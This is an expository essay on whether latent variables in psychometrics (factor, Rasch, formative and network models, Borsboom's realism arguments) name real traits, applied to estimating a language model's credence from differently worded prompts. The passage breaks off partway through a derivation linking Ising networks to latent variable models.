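# Realist and instrumentalist readings of latent variables, from psychometrics to language model credence

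## Latent variables, credences and prompt ensembles

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that researchers posit to explain why observed quantities vary together. Intelligence is the standard example. Psychologists can't measure it directly, as a scale measures weight. They have only test scores, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman built a statistical model around this pattern in 1904, and psychologists have since applied the method to personality, attitudes and mental disorders.

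Psychologists and philosophers disagree over whether latent variables correspond to anything in the world. On a realist reading, a latent variable stands for something that exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that produces people's answers. On an instrumentalist reading, it is a tool for summarizing or predicting answers and need not correspond to anything real. The same dispute now arises over language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers often ask a language model one question in many wordings, get somewhat different answers, and combine them into a single number that they call the model's confidence or credence.

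### A short intelligence test

Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people four short tests: defining words, continuing number series, rotating figures in the head, and matching symbols against the clock. Each score is an indicator, an observed result that the psychologist takes as a sign of the latent variable. The simplest account of why the four scores go together is the one-factor model, which has one equation for each test:

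Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on test i, η (eta) is that person's position on the latent variable, and εᵢ is an error term for whatever affects only that test, such as a lucky guess. The loading λᵢ is how much the expected score rises when η rises by one unit. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, point out that this is an ordinary regression equation, except that nobody has data on the explanatory variable, η. One therefore cannot check the equation for a single test, only what it implies for the scores taken together.

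If the scores and η are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are uncorrelated with one another and with η, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For four tests, loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.56 between the first two and 0.30 between the last two. The four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the model can fail to fit the data.

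A single-factor model can also mislead researchers about what its factor measures. *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, an article on scoring psychological tests, gives an example with three verbal tests and three speed tests. With a single factor, the verbal tests had loadings of 0.91 or more and the speed tests 0.28 or less, so the factor was in effect verbal ability under a more general name. A model with two factors, correlated at only 0.26, fitted the data very well and gave the speed tests much higher loadings.

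Many tests yield only right or wrong answers. A straight line will not do for these, because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. The model that Georg Rasch published in 1960 makes the probability of a correct answer a logistic function of the difference between the person's ability, θ (theta), and the item's difficulty, bᵢ, as Columbia Public Health's *Rasch Modeling* explains:

P(correct) = e^(θ − bᵢ) / (1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

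A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 0.73, and two more units raise it to 0.88. The equation is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of a correct answer are θ − bᵢ. In the Rasch model, the log-odds rise with ability at the same rate for every item. A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each item its own slope, which plays the same role as the loading in the one-factor model.

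Both models assume local independence, meaning that the indicators are statistically independent once the latent variable is held fixed. For example, suppose half of a group has high ability and answers each of two items correctly with probability 0.9, while the other half does so with probability 0.3. In the whole group, 60 per cent get the second item right. Among those who got the first item right, 75 per cent do, so the two answers are correlated. Within either half, though, a correct first answer doesn't change the chance of a correct second one, so the whole association comes from mixing the two halves. Looking for a latent variable behind a set of indicators means looking for something that, when held fixed, removes their association in this way.

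### Common causes and indices

In the one-factor model, the influence runs from the latent variable to the indicators. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, call this a common-cause or reflective model. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of dominance, measured by a questionnaire that asks people whether they would make a good military leader and whether they try to control others. Dominant people agree more often, and on this account their dominance causes them to agree.

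A formative index reverses the direction. Researchers build a person's socioeconomic status out of income, education, occupational prestige and wealth:

η = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄ + δ

The β's are weights, and δ represents contributors the researchers left out. A rise in salary raises a person's status, and nobody supposes that the status produced the salary. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, treats the case with no δ separately. In that case the score is a weighted sum by definition, and calculating it does not show whether it means anything.

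The two kinds of model differ in what happens when someone removes an indicator. Without one of several dominance items, the rest still measure dominance, only less precisely, whereas socioeconomic status without income is a different quantity. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, gives an example from the 2016 American election, in which people with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump and people with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. Which candidate "higher-status" Americans leaned towards therefore depends on the indicator used for status. Antonoplis found 147 different ways of measuring status in 152 psychology articles, and concludes that researchers should treat status as a label for a set of conditions and study each condition by itself.

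Correlations are not enough to determine which kind of model is right. Income and education are correlated, for example, and one could fit a common-cause model to them. Kruasom warns that a good fit does not establish a common cause, because indicators that share a measurement method or influence one another directly can produce much the same pattern.

### Credence and answer tokens

For a language model, the latent variable in dispute is credence, a degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links credence to action through betting. On a simple version of this link, someone who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow, and so has a credence of 0.8, should find it acceptable to pay up to $80 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains.

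A language model also computes probabilities, but of pieces of text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the sequence. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. To generate text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation.

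Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the usual ways of getting a confidence from a language model into three. A researcher can ask the model to state a percentage, ask it the same question a hundred times and count how often each answer comes back, or ask whether a statement is true and read off the probability of the token "True". Some of the probability always falls on irrelevant tokens, so researchers commonly rescale this last figure. The formula in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 give a confidence of 0.75. Treating that figure as a degree of belief in a proposition requires a further assumption, and Keeling and Street doubt that anyone has justified it.

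The probabilities also shift with the wording of the prompt. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares prompts that give the next token different log-probabilities even though they differ only in the frame around the question, such as "Question:" or "Please answer the following question:". The effect can be large. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) gave a robot-control model 20 rephrasings of each instruction. Its first movement under a rephrasing exactly matched the one under the original instruction only 10 to 43 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

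One response to variation across prompts is to use it to estimate a language model's confidence. A prompt ensemble is a set of differently worded prompts that ask the model the same question, and an ensemble estimate is a single number computed from the answers. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) takes the most common answer across rephrasings and uses its share of all the answers as the confidence. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) takes a plain average of the confidence over the original question and its paraphrases, on the reasoning that an answer the model is sure of should stay the same under rewording, while one that depends on surface cues should fluctuate. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses both the average and the share, along with a third score based on how widely the answers scatter.

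### Four wordings of one question

Suppose a language model gives these probabilities of "yes" to four wordings of a question about two lakes. The numbers are invented.

| Wording | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Is Lake Baikal deeper than Lake Tanganyika? | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Is it true that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika? | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Does Lake Baikal exceed Lake Tanganyika in depth? | 0.70 | 0.85 |
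| Of Baikal and Tanganyika, is Baikal the deeper lake? | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The plain mean of the four probabilities is 0.75. The mean of the log-odds is 1.21, which converts back to a probability of 0.77. They differ because the log-odds scale stretches the region near 0 and 1, so extreme answers count for more. The difference is slight here, but if the first wording had given 0.99, the plain mean would have been 0.77 and the mean through log-odds 0.86. Which mean to use depends on what the number is supposed to estimate.

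A realist answers that the language model has a degree of belief about the two lakes before anyone asks, and that each wording of the question elicits it with some distortion. The 0.77 is an estimate of that degree of belief, and it can be wrong. An instrumentalist answers that the 0.77 is a convenient summary of four answers, good to the extent that it helps predict a fifth answer or the truth about the lakes. On this view, if the plain mean of 0.75 predicts better, it is the better number, and there is no further fact about which number is correct.

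The two answers correspond to the two kinds of measurement model. Dropping the fourth wording raises the plain mean from 0.75 to 0.80. If the answers to the different wordings have a common cause, 0.75 and 0.80 are two estimates of the same quantity. If the ensemble is a formative index, they are different quantities with the same name, like status measured by income and status measured by education.

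### Propositions in place of people

Four answers about one pair of lakes cannot separate the model's credence from the effects of the wordings. In a Rasch-style model, the log-odds of "yes" to wording i are θ − bᵢ, where θ is the credence on the log-odds scale and bᵢ is how far that wording shifts the answer towards "no". This leaves five unknowns and only four measured log-odds. Averaging the log-odds recovers θ only if the four bᵢ happen to sum to zero.

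The remedy is to ask about many propositions using the same wordings. Only one language model is under study, so propositions take the place of test-takers, and wordings take the place of test items. The position on the latent variable, which varied from person to person in the intelligence test, now varies from proposition to proposition, and the pull of a wording replaces the difficulty of an item. This makes the common-cause model testable. The first and fourth wordings in the table differ by 1.79 in log-odds, and the Rasch version requires the same difference for every proposition. If the fourth wording gives 0.20 for some other proposition, the first should give 0.60.

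Most work that applies test theory to language models uses a different arrangement. In *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for instance, the language models are the test-takers, benchmark questions are the items, and the latent variable is a model's overall performance. A high value means that a model answers many questions correctly, but doesn't indicate how strongly it believes any particular answer.

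Earlier work has also treated propositions as test-takers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used 16 prompts to question each language model on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. The prompts included bets and decisions as well as requests for a probability. For a yes-or-no decision, they modeled the log-odds of "yes" as an intercept plus a slope times the log-odds of a latent degree of belief. Each prompt has its own intercept and slope, and they fitted the equations separately for each language model in each field.

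Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied language models that grade texts and images. They altered each grading prompt with typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, gave every version its own parameters, and let all versions share one latent variable for each thing graded. They describe that variable as the genuine quality of the text or image. But they also estimate it separately from a language model's grades and from people's, then compare the two, which makes sense only if the variable is quality as a particular grader sees it. Similarly, the θ for the two lakes describes a language model's stance towards a proposition, rather than the lakes' order of depth, which is fixed.

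In psychology, a latent variable usually differs between people, as when Jane is more intelligent than John. When the latent variable is a language model's credence, it differs between propositions within that one model, so the nearest human equivalent would be a study of one person's many beliefs.

A 0.70 chance that John solves an item may mean either that his own performance varies from one try to the next, or that 70 per cent of people with his intelligence always solve it and the others never do. As Borsboom and colleagues explain, telling these apart would take repeated trials with John's memory wiped in between. This is routine with a language model, because a researcher can start a fresh conversation as often as necessary or read the probability off directly. The 0.90 in the table therefore belongs to this proposition in this wording.

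Borsboom and colleagues stress that a model of differences between people implies almost nothing about processes inside any one of them. Likewise, even if a single latent variable neatly orders five hundred propositions from doubtful to certain, it does not follow that raising the language model's credence in one proposition would move its answers to every wording of that proposition together.

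## Does using a latent variable model commit one to a real trait?

A psychologist can fit the one-factor model to four intelligence tests without deciding whether intelligence exists. Borsboom and colleagues argue that using the model still commits the psychologist to a real trait, because much of what psychologists do with it, such as estimating a person's position on η and allowing for error, makes sense only if the latent variable stands for something real. They also limit what a realist can claim, denying that a trait which accounts for differences between people thereby explains what any one person does.

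### The symbol, the score and the trait

Psychologists use the phrase "latent variable" for two different things. The formal latent variable is the symbol η in the equations. Mathematicians can prove theorems about it, for example that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, but these theorems only state what the model's assumptions already imply. The operational latent variable is a number psychologists compute from a person's answers, usually a weighted sum. It isn't latent, since anyone with the answer sheets can calculate it.

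The standard formula for the score weights each test in proportion to λ/(1 − λ²), so among the four intelligence tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first counts 3.3 times as much as the last. A psychologist who calls the resulting sum an estimate of intelligence is making a claim that goes beyond the formula, because the mathematics holds for anything that satisfies the equations, and a good fit does not show that a latent variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that connecting the score to η requires an ontological claim about what η stands for in the world.

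Realism has two parts. Entity realism about electrons is the belief that electrons exist, and theory realism is the belief that theories are true or false according to whether they match the world. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright believes in electrons but regards theories about them as idealizations that are strictly speaking false. The opposite combination is much harder to defend, because it is difficult to conceive of a true theory about things that don't exist.

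A constructivist holds that the latent variable is a construction of the human mind and need not exist apart from measurement. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed a related view, in which science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that they agree with what people observe. Operationalism, a stricter view, goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Intelligence would then be whatever leads to a score on, say, the Stanford-Binet test, as Borsboom explains in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. An instrumentalist treats the variable as a tool for predicting or condensing data and need not say what, if anything, it refers to. An argument against one of these positions may not apply to the others.

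### If the variable is only a score

A test is unidimensional only if a single latent variable accounts for the answers to all its items. An operationalist cannot state this requirement. In a unidimensional test with items a, b and c, the variable behind a and b must also be the variable behind b and c, but an operationalist counts these as two variables because the two pairs of items are different sets of operations. Adaptive testing is equally puzzling for an operationalist. A computer chooses each person's items as the test goes on, so two people may answer quite different questions, yet the testers place both on one scale.

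This is a good argument against identifying a trait with the score on one particular list of items. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complains that psychologists routinely do this. For example, they add up the answers to a questionnaire about self-efficacy, analyze the sums, and report the results as findings about self-efficacy. Sums rank people from lowest to highest by definition, so nobody asks whether self-efficacy itself comes in degrees or in a few distinct kinds. Personality researchers similarly described five principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to condense the data, as biologically based tendencies. In 1996 Robert McCrae and colleagues found that a common-cause model with five factors fitted badly, even on tests designed around those components. They concluded that the fitting technique was at fault.

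Michael Kane, replying to Borsboom in the same issue of *Psychometrika*, defends a milder operationalism. He agrees that one cannot define intelligence by a single test and then keep using the word with all its usual connotations. But he argues that a variable defined by a measuring procedure is legitimate as long as researchers attach no theoretical claims to it. Length was once such a variable, when a platinum-iridium bar in Paris defined the meter, and that definition is still good enough for many purposes. Similarly, when a researcher with no substantive theory fits a standard unidimensional latent variable model, the resulting scale gets most or all of its meaning from the tasks in the test. On this view, the tasks define the latent scale operationally, and fitting a model to them does not make it a theoretical attribute.

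If a variable belongs to a whole domain of tasks, the argument about a, b and c no longer works. Items a and b, and items b and c, can be two samples from one domain, and adaptive testing gives each person a different sample. Unidimensionality then means that answers across the domain are independent given one number per person. The operationalist still has to say which tasks belong in the domain. As Kane observes, nobody would measure intelligence by how fast people run a mile. A realist can explain that running a mile depends little on intelligence, but an operationalist can only stipulate that it is outside the domain.

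### The choice of weights

An instrumentalist does not have to identify the latent variable with any particular score. Borsboom and colleagues object that the instrumentalist cannot justify the weights in the score. Principal components analysis, a technique for condensing data, would weight the first of the four intelligence tests about 1.3 times as heavily as the last, compared with 3.3 times in the factor model. Someone who wants only to condense data has no reason to take the weights from a model in which a latent variable generates the answers, and Borsboom and colleagues call that choice ad hoc, though they consider data reduction valuable.

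But an instrumentalist can justify the factor weights by prediction. Suppose the psychologist wants to predict people's scores on a fifth test whose correlations with the other four follow the one-factor pattern. The weighted sum of the four scores that best predicts the fifth then has the factor model's weights, with the first test counting 3.3 times as much as the last. The psychologist can check the pattern by giving people the fifth test, without having to believe that η exists.

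*Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) treats general intelligence (*g*) as a formative index, a weighted sum of test scores with no causal role. If that is right, searching for its genes or its location in the brain is useless, and the choice of weights is a practical matter that depends mainly on which predict better. Borsboom and colleagues say something similar about socioeconomic status, where a researcher can weight income and education by how well they predict health. But the weights that best predict health may not best predict voting, in which case there would be as many versions of status, or of intelligence, as there are things to predict.

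Instrumentalism also does not explain why the predictions succeed. Borsboom and colleagues mention this objection but do not rely on it. It seems to me stronger than the objection about weights.

If people's scores on four tests predict their scores on a fifth, something about those people must be responsible. It could be a single trait or several abilities that strengthen one another as children grow up.

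### Something to be wrong about

Suppose John's weighted sum is higher than Jane's, and the psychologist concludes that John is more intelligent. The model allows for a mistake and gives its probability. In the four-test example, if everything is normally distributed, the weighted sum correlates 0.89 with η and puts two randomly chosen people in the wrong order about 15 per cent of the time. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the order can be wrong only if there is a correct order, so John and Jane must have true positions on the trait. They quote the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist."

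They extend the argument to loadings and other parameters, since estimating these would be a matter of decision if they had no true values. They think Bayesian statistics does not avoid the problem, because a Bayesian spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values of a parameter and so is certain that one of them is correct.

The argument shows that an estimate needs a target, but the target need not be a trait that produces the answers. An opinion poll estimates the share of all voters who support a candidate, and it can be wrong, but the national percentage does not cause each voter's choice. Similarly, classical test theory, the older approach to test scores, defines a person's true score as the average over endless repetitions of the same test. Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, calls this an operationalist concept, yet any single score can still fall above or below the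 true score.

An antirealist can reinterpret the 15 per cent in the same way. If the one-factor pattern continued to hold as the psychologist added more tests, the errors would average out, and the ranking on the long battery would approach the ranking on η. The 15 per cent is then the chance that a very long battery would reverse the order that four tests gave. Similarly, the mean of 0.75 over four wordings of the question about Lake Baikal can differ from the mean over five hundred wordings, whether or not the language model has a credence. The possibility of error therefore does not prove that a trait exists. Nor is the 15 per cent evidence for the one-factor model, because its calculation assumes that the model holds.

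Borsboom and colleagues also argue from what it means to assume that a model is true. Statistical tests of fit calculate how surprising the data would be if the model were true. Many psychometricians say that no model is ever exactly true, but this is compatible with realism, because a model can be misspecified only if some other model would be correct. A constructivist has to replace "true" with "fits the observed answers perfectly in the whole population". A model with one latent variable and a model with two correlated latent variables can fit equally well. On the constructivist's definition, assuming that one is true would then be the same as assuming that the other is, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one.

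A constructivist can answer that the correlation is meaningful in only one of two equally good descriptions. Borsboom and colleagues concede that they have shown realism to be the natural interpretation of these procedures, but not the only possible one.

### Testing a model without believing it

Psychologists could treat test scores as the components of an index, but they usually choose a common-cause model, in which the latent variable causes the scores. Borsboom and colleagues' remaining argument is that the natural reason for this choice is a belief that the trait exists and causes the answers.

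S. B. Hood replied in 2013 that proposing a hypothesis does not commit anyone to the existence of the things it mentions. An astronomer can calculate where an unseen planet would have to be, and point a telescope there, before believing in the planet. Similarly, a psychologist can fit a common-cause model while remaining agnostic about the trait. This reply seems right, and it is compatible with what the realists wrote a year after their first article. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A test may fail the first condition, and fitting a model does not settle whether the attribute exists.

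Hood still thinks that researchers must accept a weaker form of realism, on which hypotheses about unobservable things can in principle be justified, because otherwise there would be no point in testing common-cause models. Hood also holds that estimating people's abilities requires believing that those abilities exist. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, rejects both claims. Following van Fraassen, Peterson argues that accepting a model requires only the belief that it is empirically adequate, and that someone can estimate an ability while thinking only that it might exist.

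Peterson supports this with answers from 1,200 people to twelve statements about their work, such as "I feel competent at my job." The statements are meant to reflect three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. One common rule of thumb for deciding which statements indicate which need keeps all twelve. Another, which also counts smaller loadings, discards half because they load on more than one factor. Both models pass the usual tests of fit. On the comparative fit index, where values of at least 0.9 count as acceptable, the twelve-item model scores 0.946 and the six-item model 0.998. Peterson regards the models as mutually exclusive, so if the data justified believing that either was true, they would justify believing both, which is a contradiction. The data can, without contradiction, justify believing that both are empirically adequate.

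The two models can both be true, which weakens the example. If the twelve-item model is true and each statement reflects only one need, then the model for the six remaining statements is also true, since leaving out items does not change how the others relate to the three needs. The models exclude each other only if the list of items defines the factor, which a realist denies. A better example is that six distinct personality types could produce the same covariances as five continuous personality factors. Even then, a realist could treat the two hypotheses as equally probable without believing both. Peterson's contradiction arises only if justification has to guarantee truth, and scientists do not usually require that of evidence.

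Peterson's positive proposal does not depend on the example, and it shows that a researcher can fit a common-cause model without being a realist. But it offers only a limited kind of explanation. For Peterson, an explanation is an empirically adequate answer to a "why" question and need not identify what brings the phenomenon about. Peterson judges empirical adequacy by fit indices, which describe how answers vary together in the data at hand, not how they would change if somebody changed the trait. Kane similarly argues that saying some unspecified attribute causes the answers makes little practical difference until somebody uses the claim to justify predictions about other tasks or settings, which then need evidence of their own. A researcher who only ranks people or forecasts scores can therefore remain agnostic about the trait, but one who looks for the genes or brain processes behind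 intelligence has taken on the realist's claim.

### Einstein and the fruit fly

Borsboom and colleagues argue that even if intelligence is real and the one-factor model is true of a population, it doesn't follow that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. Their argument begins with two ways to read the claim that John has a 0.70 chance of solving an item. On the stochastic subject interpretation, John would solve the item in 70% of his own repeated attempts. On the repeated sampling interpretation, 70% of people with John's level of intelligence solve it.

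Local homogeneity means that the same model holds for each individual as for the group. Ellis and van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this assumption does not follow from the rest of the model. Testing it directly would require repeated trials on one person with their memory wiped in between, which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick imagined in 1968 as brainwashing. Such trials are feasible with a language model, but repeating one question shows only how the answers to that question vary.

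The causal argument also requires causes and effects to vary together. Among people, differences in intelligence go with differences in expected scores, and a realist can add that the differences in intelligence come first. There is no such variation within Einstein, because the model gives him one fixed position on η. Suppose we say he would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. If we mean that he would have scored lower with John's intelligence, we are only comparing two people. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein with the intelligence of a fruit fly. He would certainly fail the test, but we know this from how people differ from fruit flies, and we learn nothing from it about how Einstein's mind works.

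For height, we know that a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. Platform shoes would help Einstein reach a high shelf, just as replacing him with a taller person would. Nobody has shown this for intelligence, and simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues give reason to doubt it. The researchers created artificial people whose answers over time followed different models, with one factor for some people and two or more for others. When they fitted a model to everyone's answers at a single moment, one or two factors gave an excellent fit, even when most individuals had a different structure. Because the researchers knew how each artificial person worked, this is strong evidence that a model can fit the differences between people without describing each individual.

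When Einstein completes the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he might read the item, hold the numbers in working memory, try out some rules, notice that each number is the sum of the previous two, and write 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps, but it could still affect his answer. A description of colliding molecules need not mention temperature either, and temperature does affect thermometers. Borsboom and colleagues reply that the same process produces every thermometer reading, whereas two equally intelligent people may fail an item for different reasons. One may have trouble remembering a series of patterns, and the other may have trouble imagining rotations.

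The gap between groups and individuals may be smaller for some attributes than for others. Arousal may vary within a person over time in the same way it varies between people, which would make it locally homogeneous. Distress might have one dimension for some people and several for others. A very stable trait may distinguish people without explaining changes within any of them, and Borsboom and colleagues call such a trait locally irrelevant. They think it could still be real, as a property of a population that no individual has.

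### Can a position in a population be a cause?

Weinberger objected to this last idea in a 2015 article, *If Intelligence is a Cause, It is a Within-Subjects Cause*. The argument uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which intervening on a cause would change its effects. A variable that has effects in a population must have them in some part of it, and Weinberger takes the smallest parts to be individual people. Anyone who thinks that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores must then accept that there is at least one person whose score would change if their intelligence were changed.

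Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, accepts much of this but argues that a person's position on a latent variable is relative to other people's. If John's score on *g* is 1, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that means only that 84 per cent of the population are below him. An intervention could therefore lower his score to 0 without changing him, by raising everyone else. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey at the end of the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he would have lost it if another cyclist had ridden faster. By contrast, whether John smokes is not relative to what anyone else does, so an intervention on his smoking has to change him.

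The reply keeps the word "cause" but gives up what the realist reading requires, which is that the trait produces John's answers. If everyone else becomes more intelligent, John's rank falls, but he still answers the same 40 questions correctly. Borsboom grants that the example works only when the test score is also expressed relative to the population. A trait of this kind affects only how John compares with others. Borsboom does not recommend this interpretation either, and notes that research on genes for intelligence or the effect of antidepressants on depression hardly makes sense if it concerns only differences between people. Weinberger's demand is therefore right for a realist who wants the trait to explain answers, even if Pearl's theory does not strictly require everyone to accept it.

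Data about groups can still be evidence about individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, point out that people who type faster tend to make fewer errors because they are better typists, but forcing any one of them to type faster produces more errors. Yet scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people. Borsboom and Haslbeck think comparisons between people limit which theories of the individual can be true but don't directly show how any individual works.

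If a language model is 75 per cent confident that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika, its confidence should not depend on which other propositions a researcher asks about. But a Rasch-style model fitted to many propositions and wordings does not provide such a number by itself. Adding 1 to every proposition's position θ and every wording's shift bᵢ leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so the answers determine only how far apart the propositions are. To turn positions into credences, the researcher also has to fix the point of even odds, for example by assuming that the wording shifts average to zero.

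## Network models and why they can fit the same data

People who sleep badly are tired the next day, and tired people find it hard to concentrate. Insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration therefore tend to occur together, even if no disorder causes all three. A network model represents such symptoms as indicators that influence one another directly, with no common cause.

Psychologists have proposed network models of depression, personality and intelligence as alternatives to common-cause models. The two kinds of model give different accounts of what produces people's answers, but they can assign exactly the same probability to every possible pattern of answers. When they do, a larger sample doesn't help to decide between them.

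### Insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration

On a common-cause account, depression causes poor sleep, fatigue and poor concentration. On a network account, poor sleep leads to fatigue, fatigue impairs concentration and may also disturb sleep, and "depression" is a name for a cluster of symptoms that keep one another going. A pill that acts only on sleep should also relieve fatigue if the network account is right, but should relieve only the insomnia if the common-cause account is right.

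The standard network model for yes-or-no answers comes from physics, where Ernst Ising used it in 1925 to describe magnets. Each particle in a magnet points up or down, and neighboring particles tend to line up. For symptoms, let xᵢ be +1 if a person has symptom i and −1 if not. The probability of a whole pattern of symptoms is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/Z) exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

Here τᵢ (tau) is the threshold for symptom i, which is positive if people tend to have that symptom whatever their other symptoms. The coupling between symptoms i and j is cᵢⱼ. The product xᵢxⱼ is +1 when a person has both symptoms or neither, and −1 when the person has only one, so a positive coupling makes the two symptoms tend to occur together. Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all symptom patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

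Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, work through a chain of three variables, which can stand for the three symptoms. They set every threshold to −0.1 and the coupling to 0.5 between insomnia and fatigue and between fatigue and poor concentration. Insomnia and poor concentration have no coupling. About 35 per cent of people then have no symptoms, and 19 per cent have all three. Poor concentration occurs in 54 per cent of people with insomnia and 33 per cent of people without it, although neither symptom affects the other directly. Whether or not people have insomnia, poor concentration occurs in 69 per cent of those with fatigue and 23 per cent of those without it.

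If insomnia and poor concentration are linked only through fatigue, holding fatigue fixed removes the association between them. If an unobserved disorder caused all three symptoms, and no symptom tracked it perfectly, some association would remain. A network with missing links can therefore produce different data from a single common cause. The two are difficult to tell apart when every symptom is linked to every other.

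The strength of the couplings also affects how a network responds to shocks. Epskamp and colleagues suggest that a person with weakly coupled symptoms might become depressed only after something like the death of a spouse, whereas an annoying phone call might be enough for a person whose symptoms are strongly coupled.

### Intelligence without a general factor

Psychologists have usually explained the positive correlations among cognitive tests by a general factor, *g*. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed an explanation, borrowed from ecology, that doesn't need one. A lake with clean water may also have many plants and fish, and biologists can explain this by how these things support one another, without positing a general factor.

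In the mutualism model, cognitive abilities take the place of species. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The growth of ability i is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The left-hand side is the rate at which ability xᵢ is growing, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is a limit that depends on the person's resources, such as the size or speed of the relevant brain systems. Without help from other abilities, growth slows as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ and stops when it gets there. The last term is the help. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j supports ability i, and the more a person has of ability j, the more it helps. The a's and K's differ from person to person, while the M's are the same for everyone.

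Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up above its own limit, Kᵢ, by an amount that depends on the others. Suppose there are two abilities, each supporting the other with M = 0.5. If Jane's limits are 3 and 3, both of her abilities end at 6. If John's limits are 4 and 3, his abilities end at 7.33 and 6.67. John's limit is higher than Jane's for only one ability, but he ends up better at both. If the two limits vary independently across people with equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

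Van der Maas and colleagues simulated a thousand people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limits independently and set every M to 0.05. The final scores correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. When they set every M to zero, the correlations disappeared. They then kept M at zero but drew limits that correlated at 0.5, as they would if a general factor influenced them, and the scores looked much the same as under mutualism. For these settings, mutualism and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances. Some patterns of support, such as abilities supporting one another in a circle, have no equivalent factor model.

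The correlations remained positive even when about a fifth of the M's were negative, meaning that some abilities hindered others. In another simulation, abilities supported those in their own group of four more strongly (0.08) than those in other groups (0.02). The scores then had four group factors with a general factor above them, a structure psychologists also find in real test scores. But the support can't be too strong. With 16 abilities and equal M's, growth never stops if M is above 1/15.

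These simulations show only that mutual support could produce the correlations, because van der Maas and colleagues chose the values of M and K instead of estimating them from people's scores. The model also offers an explanation of why test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts performance at 18, and why the correlation rises during childhood. In the model, the starting levels of the abilities have no effect on their final levels.

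*Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* argues that if mutualism is right, *g* is only an index, like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarizes share prices and does not cause economic growth. Like health, *g* would have no genes specifically for it and no location in the body, although working memory and other components of intelligence might well have both. Such an index could reasonably include the number of books a person owns, if owning books helps abilities to grow.

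Geneticists could still find genes that correlate with *g*. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising one person's limit for a single ability by one unit raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. A gene that affected only the resources for memory would therefore correlate with every test. But geneticists would not find a mechanism that all such genes share, because one person may have a high *g* mainly through memory and another mainly through language.

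### From couplings to a latent variable

The simulations suggest that a network and a common cause can produce similar data. For yes-or-no answers, it has been proved that they can produce the same data. The proof is simplest for a network in which every pair of answers has the same positive coupling, c.

Let s be the sum of a person's answers. Three "yes" answers give s = 3, and two "yes" answers and a "no" give s = 1. Squaring s produces each xᵢ², which is always 1, and twice the product of every pair of answers:

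s² = n + 2 Σ xᵢxⱼ

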